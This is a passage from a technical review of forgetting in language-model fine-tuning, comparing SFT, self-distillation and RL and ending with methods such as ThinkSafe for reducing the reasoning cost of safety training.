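In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed keeping the informed teacher and dropping the student's attempts. In their method, gold-conditioned distillation, the teacher and student both read the reference answer $y^{*}$ one token at a time. The teacher's prompt also contains the complete reference and an instruction to repeat it. Training minimises the forward KL at each position:

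$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y^{*},y^{*}_{<n})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{*}_{<n})\big)$$

The method is off-policy and requires no text generation. It differs from SFT only in its target at each position. SFT trains the student to assign all of the probability to the reference token, while the informed teacher assigns most of it to that token and leaves some for reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight".

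The researchers looked at the positions in tool-calling answers where the teacher gave the reference token the lowest probability. On average, the base model gave that token a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gave it 0.55. After training, the SFT model gave it 0.94 and the gold-conditioned model 0.86, so the gold-conditioned model kept more probability on its earlier alternatives.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, three sets of science questions and LiveNews, which asks about events after the models' training data ended. To prevent simple memorisation, they trained the models on reworded versions of the 400 test questions and answers. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new task, followed by the average score on five general benchmarks.

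| Model | Trained on | Base model | SFT | SDFT | Gold-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Tools | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tools | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tools | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Tools | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |
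| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | News | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | News | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

Models trained with gold-conditioned distillation usually learned slightly more than those trained with SFT and forgot a similar amount. Averaged over tool calling and science, the method's lead over SFT was 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the model.

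With SDFT, the model learned almost none of the news. Zhu and colleagues tried five or six learning rates, and none brought the results close to those of their own method. A student that has no knowledge of an event writes a wrong answer, so the teacher has to correct text that is wrong from the start. Shenfeld and colleagues got a much better result with natural disasters, probably because they had many questions about each article and their teacher could also read the article, whereas the teacher in the news experiment saw only a short answer.

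The other SDFT scores are weaker evidence against the method. Training Llama on tool calls made it worse at them, which suggests a problem with the settings. The learning-rate search covered only the news data. One of the four models also has 3B parameters, the size at which Shenfeld and colleagues themselves found SDFT weaker than SFT.

For the two smallest models, the tool-calling results support the claim that SDFT causes less forgetting. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 25 points on the new task and lost 1.6 on the general benchmarks with SDFT, compared with a gain of 27 and a loss of 5.0 with SFT. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also lost less per point gained with SDFT than with SFT. The pattern did not hold for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose IFEval score fell from 41 to 17 after SDFT.

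When Zhu and colleagues switched their method to reverse KL, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 55.7% on tool calling and from 38.0% to 11.0% on the news. The larger drop on the news fits the behaviour of the two gradients, since the right token for an unknown fact starts with almost no probability. The teacher also had to lag behind the student. When they copied the student into the teacher after every update, accuracy on tool calling fell to zero.

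Two simpler ways of softening SFT did not match the informed teacher. A penalty for moving away from the base model did not help the model learn the news, and a strong penalty hindered learning. Spreading a little of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary added at most about three points on tool calling and sometimes lowered the score. The informed teacher spreads probability only over tokens that fit the context.

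## Why targets close to the model's distribution may cause less forgetting

Target rewriting and Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT both train a model on text that it was already fairly likely to write. Explanations of why this should reduce forgetting often merge three claims:

- Text in the model's own style causes less forgetting than text in another writer's style.
- Text sampled from the current model causes less forgetting than text written in advance, even if the same model wrote both.
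- A model whose answers to the new prompts have changed little will also behave much as before on old prompts.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

### The push from a single token

SFT is the special case of forward KL in which the teacher gives the target token all of the probability. If token $v$ has probability $p_v$, one step of SFT pushes its raw score, or logit, by an amount proportional to

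$$1-p_v\ \text{ if } v \text{ is the target token},\qquad -p_v\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Training pushes a target token's logit up by an amount proportional to one minus the token's probability. The push is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01, which is about ten times as large. Training also pushes down the logits of the other tokens, and the most probable ones are pushed down most. If the model gives "First" a probability of 0.9 and "Let" 0.01, training on "Let" pushes down the logit of "First" with a size of 0.9.

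Small updates can still add up over a whole dataset, so their direction matters too. Suppose the model opens with "First" nine times out of ten. When it is trained on its own samples, the logit for "First" rises by 0.1 each time that word appears and falls by 0.9 each time another word appears instead, so the changes cancel on average. If the training text always opens with "Let", every example shifts the logits in the same direction until the model does too.

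This argument is about logits, so it leaves much about forgetting unexplained. The push is 0.99 for a word with probability 0.01 and 0.9999 for one with probability 0.0001, so an unusual word and a nearly impossible one get almost the same push. Common optimisers such as Adam also divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so weaker pushes need not mean proportionally smaller steps, though Yang and colleagues did measure smaller weight changes when they rewrote more of the targets. The formula also doesn't show which weights old abilities depend on.

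### Two correct answers at different distances

A toy example illustrates the drawback of training on a foreign style. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly in its own style with probability 0.3, correctly in a foreign style with probability 0.001, and incorrectly the rest of the time. Two ways of training the model both give perfect accuracy.

| | Base model | Keeps its correct answers in proportion | Copies the foreign answer |
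|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, own style | 0.300 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Correct, foreign style | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.699 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(new‖base) | 0 | 1.20 nats | 6.91 nats |

Keeping only the correct answers divides their probabilities by 0.301, so the divergence is $-\ln 0.301=1.20$ nats. Copying the foreign answer gives the same accuracy but a divergence of $-\ln 0.001=6.91$ nats.

No perfectly accurate model can get below 1.20 nats here, and training only on the own-style answer gives $-\ln 0.3$, which also rounds to 1.20. Target rewriting could therefore achieve nearly all of the possible reduction, as long as the model might have written the rewrite unaided.

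Sampling from the model automatically favors targets close to its own distribution. A thousand samples would contain about 300 correct answers in the model's own style and one in the foreign style, so a method that rewards correct samples rarely encounters the foreign style. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that discarding the wrong samples gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model's, as measured by KL(new‖base). They also prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfectly accurate distribution that the model can represent. The second proof requires a convex family of models, meaning that a blend of any two achievable models is also achievable. Neural networks don't generally have this property, so for them the result is at best a tendency.

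The order of the two distributions matters again. The base model gives wrong answers 69.9% of the time, so KL(base‖new) is infinite for any model that never gives one. Suppose that both trained models still answer wrongly 1% of the time, and that the one copying the foreign style keeps the base model's ratio of own-style to wrong answers. KL(base‖new) is then 2.61 nats for the model that kept its own style and 4.24 nats for the model that copied the foreign one. The ranking is the same as with KL(new‖base), but the gap is much smaller.

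### Does the shift on new prompts predict forgetting?

Because reinforcement learning (RL) seemed to cause less forgetting than SFT, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. As the language model learned the new tasks, its scores on six benchmarks of older skills barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when it was trained on mathematics.

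To find out what determines the amount of forgetting, the researchers built a much smaller experiment that they could run to convergence many times. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to recognise whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could answer the digit question with any digit of the same parity, so it had many equally accurate ways to answer. For a picture of a 4, "2" was as correct as "4". They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes.

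They fitted a separate curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of how much the network had changed. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that a curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
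| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

In the language-model experiments, KL(base‖new) gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy. The proofs concern KL(new‖base), but this mismatch may matter little because the two directions gave almost equally good results in the toy experiments.

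They also tested the rival explanation that RL retains more because it changes fewer weights. RL only appeared to change fewer weights because training used a low-precision number format, which loses very small updates to rounding. With a more precise format, the apparent difference disappeared and the models performed just as well.

A high $R^2$ can arise even if the shift doesn't cause the forgetting, because a longer run or a higher learning rate usually increases both. Two further tests are more convincing because they changed the targets directly. In one, the researchers found the perfectly accurate digit labeling that diverged least from the base network, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Neither SFT run sampled from the model being trained, so fixed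 targets can work well if they lead to a solution close to the base model.

Sampling from the current model seems to be a reliable way to find such a solution. On the science questions, the team compared four methods that differed in whether they used fresh samples and whether they penalised wrong answers. The two that used fresh samples retained more and stayed closer to the base model. Penalising wrong answers made little difference.

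### Fresh samples and stored ones

If style alone explained the reduced forgetting, a model trained only on answers it wrote before training began would forget little. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing* with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8B parameters. They trained each model to follow formatting instructions (IFEval), answer academic questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on MATH and two sets of safety prompts.

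Each model was trained separately on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on correct answers it had written itself before training, and with GRPO. The table gives the results for the two smallest models. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, and KL(base‖new) is estimated from 100 test prompts for the new task.

| Model and new task | Loss: 70B model's answers | Own stored answers | RL | KL: 70B model's answers | Own stored answers | RL |
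|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 | 1,254.7 | 796.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 47.8 | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 846.6 | 896.1 | 34.9 |

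Training on the models' own stored answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in three of the six cases and more in the other three. This poor result for own-style text conflicts with the findings of Gupta et al. and Wu et al., whose models kept most of their old abilities after training on their own correct answers.

The training settings may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for these two models, five times the rate that Wu and colleagues used for Llama 3 on MBPP. Lowering their rate reduced the forgetting from stored answers, but the model was less accurate on the new task, even with more passes over the data. Some of the larger models' losses also look more like a breakdown than ordinary forgetting. After SFT on Countdown, the 8B Llama's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0%.

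Chen and colleagues had the Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass over the data. On IFEval and MMLU, SFT on these answers reached at least about the same accuracy on the new task as before, with little or no forgetting. One likely reason is that stored answers stop matching the model once training begins, because repeating the same correct answers makes the model assign them ever higher probability. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked nearly as well as GRPO, although another copy of the model had written those answers.

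The team ruled out two other explanations for RL's advantage. GRPO normally penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, but removing this penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with an older RL method, which lacks GRPO's way of comparing answers, learned less but forgot similarly little in most cases.

Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT experiments did not settle whether fixed answers from an informed teacher would cause more forgetting than corrections to the student's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this comparison for SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program. SFT on a fixed set of the teacher's successful answers led to weaker coding and more forgetting than SDPO. Since the SFT model was also worse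 at coding, its extra forgetting can't be explained by it having learned more.

Training on a model's own current outputs is not enough to prevent forgetting, though. *Denser ≠ Better* trained a model with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, the model's mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, then fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Its tool-use score was 48.9% before any training and 9.9% at the end. The model trained with GRPO finished above the base model in every category. Both methods used the model's own current attempts, so the difference must come from how they turned those attempts into updates.

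Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the text while holding the rest of the training fixed. They found no consistent benefit from fresh samples, and the learning rate had a much larger effect. Their teachers were larger models, so the experiment tests sampling more directly than self-distillation.

### Distributions with several peaks

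RL retains old behaviour well, which is surprising because RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model amounts to minimising a reverse KL divergence, and reverse KL makes a student drop some of its teacher's ways of answering. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which answers are points on a line and a bell curve represents each kind of behaviour.

The ideal distribution in the simulation has 75% of its probability in an old peak at −3 and 25% in a new peak at 3.5. The model is first a single bell curve near the old peak, so it has to stretch or move away from that peak to cover the new one. As one would expect, reverse KL causes slightly more forgetting. By the time the model covers 90% more of the new peak than it did at the start, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

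The result changes when the model starts with two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moves the spare curve to the new peak. Samples from the old curve already fit the ideal distribution, so they barely change the model, and the old curve stays in place. Forward KL trains only on data from the new peak. It first widens the spare curve and then moves probability into it from the old one, which reduces the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-curve model, because it already has many kinds of behaviour.

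The result of the comparison depends partly on the settings. The researchers used a learning rate fifteen times higher for forward KL than for reverse KL, because forward KL failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate. When they placed the new peak further from the spare curve, reverse KL started to cause forgetting too.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. In the simplest version, the model already has perfect copies of the old and new peaks and only has to choose $\beta$, the share of probability in the old one. If the peaks don't overlap, the forward-KL loss on new data alone is

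$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 1.39 nats when $\beta=0.75$, 0.11 when $\beta=0.1$ and zero only when $\beta=0$. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, although the model could represent both. If the peaks overlap, the formula changes, but the best share is still zero.

For reverse KL, they use a target that contains the old behaviour with some chosen share $\alpha$:

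$$p_\alpha=\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

The loss is lowest when $\beta=\alpha$, so the model keeps the right amount of old behaviour. If the old peak is already in the right place, the gradient that could move it is roughly proportional to $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the old and new peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

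These two results differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL, since only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. If the reverse-KL target were also the new peak alone, keeping any old behaviour would make the loss infinite when the peaks don't overlap, so the best share of old behaviour would again be zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the forward-KL training data shows the old behaviour, the best share is exactly $\lambda$. In this model, retention therefore depends on whether the target includes the old behaviour. RL with a penalty for leaving the base model has a target that does, but Chen and colleagues found that RL usually retained just as much without the penalty.

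The same analysis covers Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT. The student ends up with the same share of old behaviour as the teacher has when conditioned on the demonstration, and the total push on a correct old peak stays finite. The proof assumes that the student and teacher start close together, that training uses reverse KL, and that the demonstration keeps pulling the teacher back to a fixed state. If the demonstration made the teacher lose the old behaviour, the student would lose it too.

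A more basic limitation of both the simulation and the theorems is that they have no prompts. They put old and new behaviour in a single distribution, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, and making the answer to an arithmetic problem near certain doesn't in itself make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request. The peaks can represent competing styles of answer to the same prompt, but not behaviour on different prompts. If training on arithmetic weakens refusals, it must be because the same weights produce both.

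### Reasoning as paths through a graph

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, October 2026) proposes a theory in which shared weights are central. It models reasoning as a path through a graph. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and nodes that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Steps within a cluster are easy, while steps between clusters are the difficult ideas a solution needs. A task gives the model an input and a starting node, and the model succeeds if its path ends in the right cluster.

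SFT trains the model on every step of a correct path. In self-distillation, the teacher receives a hint that lists only the difficult steps, and the student generates its own path. The teacher and student agree wherever the hint adds no information, so an update changes the model's choices only at the nodes where the difficult steps begin.

Suppose an old task requires the model to factor an expression early on, while the demonstrations for a new task always expand it. SFT on these demonstrations trains the model to expand, and if the two tasks have similar inputs, the model also becomes less likely to factor on the old task. A hint that mentions only the difficult step later in the solution doesn't push the model toward either factoring or expanding.

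Uemura and Suzuki prove that after self-distillation, a model is at least as likely as before to produce the difficult steps it learned for earlier tasks. SFT drives the probability of old solutions towards zero if they conflict with the new demonstrations, but other old solutions can survive. The theory also predicts that self-distillation leaves some of the base model's routine errors in place, whereas SFT can correct them because it trains every step.

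The result follows largely from its assumptions. One is that tasks with related inputs never conflict at a difficult step, so all conflicts occur at easy steps, which self-distillation doesn't train. If two tasks needed different difficult steps from the same state, the guarantee would no longer apply. The result also requires the base model to be good at the easy steps already and to give each difficult step a small but nonzero probability.

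The accompanying experiments fit the theory but don't test those assumptions. One used an artificial graph with 13 clusters, built to satisfy the assumptions. Over four tasks in sequence, the model kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost much of that ability with SFT. The other trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability. Algebra performance held up under self-distillation and dropped sharply under SFT. Each hint changed the teacher at one mistaken branching point, and the researchers limited the size of the change. SFT instead trained on every remaining step of a solution. The two methods therefore differed in how much they were set up to change, as well as in whose text they used.

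Real self-distillation is less sparse, because an SDFT or SDPO teacher gives probabilities at every token and some of its corrections concern wording or layout. The theory would apply best where the teacher and student agree almost everywhere, as in the weather example, where nearly all of the correction was to the tool's name.

### From new prompts to old ones

KL divergence on the new prompts is an attractive warning signal because it is easy to measure during training, but it can't guarantee anything about other prompts. For example, a model trained on arithmetic could have zero divergence on arithmetic questions and still comply with every harmful request it used to refuse.

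Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, because updates that leave the arithmetic answers alone have no particular reason to damage refusals. What connects the two is the way each set of outputs depends on the weights. Let $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ be tables of how strongly each output on old and new prompts responds to each weight, and let $e$ be the errors on the new outputs. For a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a squared-error loss, the old outputs change by approximately

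$$\Delta f_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,J_{\text{old}}J_{\text{new}}^{\top}e$$

If the old and new outputs depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the product $J_{\text{old}}J_{\text{new}}^{\top}$ is close to zero and the old outputs barely change, even if the new ones change a lot. If the product is large, a small change in the outputs on new prompts can come with a large change in the outputs on old ones. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses this product to predict, before training on a new regression task starts, how outputs on the old task will change.

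A guarantee is possible if one measures the divergence on old prompts instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

$$|\text{change in average old-task score}|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on old-task prompts, measured along answers that the old model writes. For scores between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the change to 10 points. At 0.01 nats, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of scores. Even when divergence is measured on old-task prompts, the bound is therefore useful only if the model has changed very little.

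Luo and colleagues also trained models that read both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, financial charts and questions from medical books. RL caused substantial forgetting. They think earlier studies missed this because they used older or narrower tasks. Adding GRPO's usual penalty, which limits divergence on the current task's prompts, did not reduce the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. This suggests that a small shift on new prompts is not enough to protect old behaviour.

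In Chen and colleagues' table, too, the SFT run with the larger divergence on new prompts had the smaller drop in performance on old tasks in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT. Across all their models, tasks and methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Pooling the tasks probably weakens it, since divergences on Countdown were many times larger than on the other two. RL had by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting every time, so divergence can distinguish training that causes very little forgetting from training that causes a lot, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two SFT datasets.

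How similar the old and new tasks are may explain some of these exceptions. In *Denser ≠ Better*, models trained on a single subject with SDPO mostly improved on test questions that were very similar to the training questions or very different from them. They got worse mainly on moderately similar questions, such as those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. These questions may be similar enough for the training to affect the answers, but too different to benefit from it.

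Developers rarely have prompts for everything a model could do, which also limits replay. They can still measure divergence on the behaviour they most want to protect, such as refusing harmful requests.

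## Self-generated data in safety training

Safety training is fine-tuning, so it can damage other abilities, just as training on arithmetic can damage refusals. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, have shown some of the largest losses. Several teams have tried to limit the damage by having the model write its own safety data. But under some conditions, a model that keeps learning from its own safe answers almost completely stops refusing harmful requests.

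### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this damage in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful requests with safer replies, once with each of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each reply is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model wrote the replies, with long reasoning.

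In the table, "Reasoning" is average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and "Harmful" is the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer. Both are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SFT on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

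DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers but lowered reasoning scores by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the scores by 7 points but only halved the harmful answers.

*SAVeR²* (2026) turns the idea into a definition. If $J$ is a model's reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards, then

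$$\text{safety tax}=\max\{0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\}$$

This formula does not include how much safety the model gained, so a method can have a low tax because it taught the model very little. One has to read the tax alongside a safety score.

Huang and colleagues noticed that training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by only one point, compared with seven or eight points for two other models. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so they guessed that familiar safety data harms reasoning less. However, the DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain also learned less from it. Its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

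### Rewriting existing refusals

If the guess is right, applying target rewriting to the safety data should help. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three datasets in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B restate each example's reasoning and final reply in its own words. They kept the original if the output was too long or described the rewriting task instead of carrying it out.

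Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe replies to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original | Rewritten | Safe replies: original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning performance with DirectRefusal, over half with R1-ACT and a fifth with STAR-1. The best of the three models still scored nine points below its original score.

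Familiar wording may not fully explain the gain. DirectRefusal trains the model to stop thinking almost immediately, while a restatement in the model's own words presumably varies more and may run longer. The tests also cut off answers at 5,000 tokens, which penalises longer thinking. That may be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, one of the tests, compared with 57.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

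Xie and colleagues could use rewriting because every request in their data already had a safe reply. Most collections of harmful requests don't include such replies. A developer could get them from a stronger model, but they would then be unlike the writing of the model being trained, which is the problem rewriting was meant to avoid. Having the model being trained write the replies doesn't work well either, because a model that needs safety training will often comply with harmful requests.

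### ThinkSafe

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park et al., January 2026) proposed telling the model to refuse harmful requests and then training it on its own responses. The method needs only a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones.

1. A frozen copy of the model reads each harmful request after the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It writes its reasoning and a reply.
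2. The same copy answers each harmless request with no added instruction.
3. A guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, checks everything. The researchers discard the unsafe answers.
4. The model trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed from the prompt.

If $I$ is the instruction and $p_0$ the frozen copy, training on a harmful request $x$ uses

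$$y\sim p_0(\,\cdot\mid I,x),\qquad L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

for every $y$ that the guard accepts. This is context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021, with a filter added. It assumes that the model can already recognise a harmful request and explain why it is harmful, and merely fails to do so unprompted. With the instruction, Qwen3-8B almost always refused, and the guard rejected only 0.16% of its answers to harmful requests. For the much weaker DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, it rejected 12.9%.

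Lee and colleagues also worked out how far safety training has to move a model. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the model's unaided answers to a request that the guard would accept, and let $p_0^{+}$ be the distribution of those accepted answers. For any target distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_0)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_0^{+})$$

The first term measures how much the model must change to always be safe. If the model refuses a request one time in ten, this term is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30 nats, regardless of who writes the refusals. The second term measures the additional change needed to refuse in an unfamiliar way. It is zero only if the targets are the model's own refusals in their usual proportions.

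The instruction changes those proportions. Suppose half of the model's unaided refusals are brief and half are long, and the instruction makes 90% of them brief. This adds 0.37 nats of divergence from the base model. Lee and colleagues therefore prove only that ThinkSafe stays closer to the base model than an outside teacher would if the instruction distorts the refusals less than the teacher does. They did find that ThinkSafe's data was far more predictable for the models. On Qwen3-1.7B, its perplexity was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1.

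Sampling refusals without the instruction would avoid the distortion, but it selects mainly requests that the model already handles safely. Lee and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-8B with a rule from earlier work, which keeps a request only if five sampled answers are all safe. A request that the model refuses half the time passes this test only 3% of the time. Training on the selected requests did not make the model safer.

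#### Results with adapters

In the next table, "Errors" is the average of four rates. Three are the shares of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which are sets of harmful requests. The fourth is the share of wrong refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. "Reasoning" is the average score on four tests. All the models were trained with low-rank adapters.

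| Model | Errors: base | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: base | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
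| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe made every model safer and never lowered reasoning scores by more than about a point. SafeChain is a weak baseline here because it made three of the four Qwen models less safe. STAR-1, a set of 1,000 carefully filtered examples from a larger model, did better than SafeChain. On R1-Distill-8B, it reduced errors to 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for ThinkSafe, but lowered the reasoning score by three points.

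Some of the reasoning gains are fragile. R1-Distill-1.5B gained 3.5 points, but almost all of that came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The safety gains look more reliable, although the same guard model that filtered the training data also judged the harmful answers. When Lee and colleagues filtered with a different guard model, the results hardly changed.

The best evidence that the source of the text matters is an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data from R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points to about 42%, well below R1-Distill-1.5B's own score of 53.8%. Imitating a weaker reasoner can't alone explain the fall, and a clash between the two models' writing styles is a plausible cause.

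However, training on the model's own text was not enough by itself to preserve reasoning performance. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3-4B's reasoning score dropped from 77.2% to 57.8%, even though the model had written all of the training text. A model that learns to skip its reasoning on some requests may start to skip it on others, which would also explain much of the damage from DirectRefusal.

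#### Fixed answers or fresh ones

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two methods that have the model write new answers throughout training. One was GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, with the guard's verdict as the main reward. The other was on-policy self-distillation with the same refusal instruction in the teacher's prompt. They ran the comparison only on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Errors | Reasoning | Hours |
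|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL loss on harmless requests | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

Fresh answers raised reasoning scores by less than two points and took many times longer. The researchers achieved nearly as much with less compute by replacing the usual loss on harmless requests with the KL divergence from the base model's full next-token probabilities, which specify more exactly the behaviour the model should keep.

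### On-policy safety alignment

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, came to a more favourable view of fresh answers in May 2026. Their method, OPSA, resembles Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT, with an instruction in place of the demonstration and a teacher that stays frozen. The loss again compares the two at every position of the student's answer:

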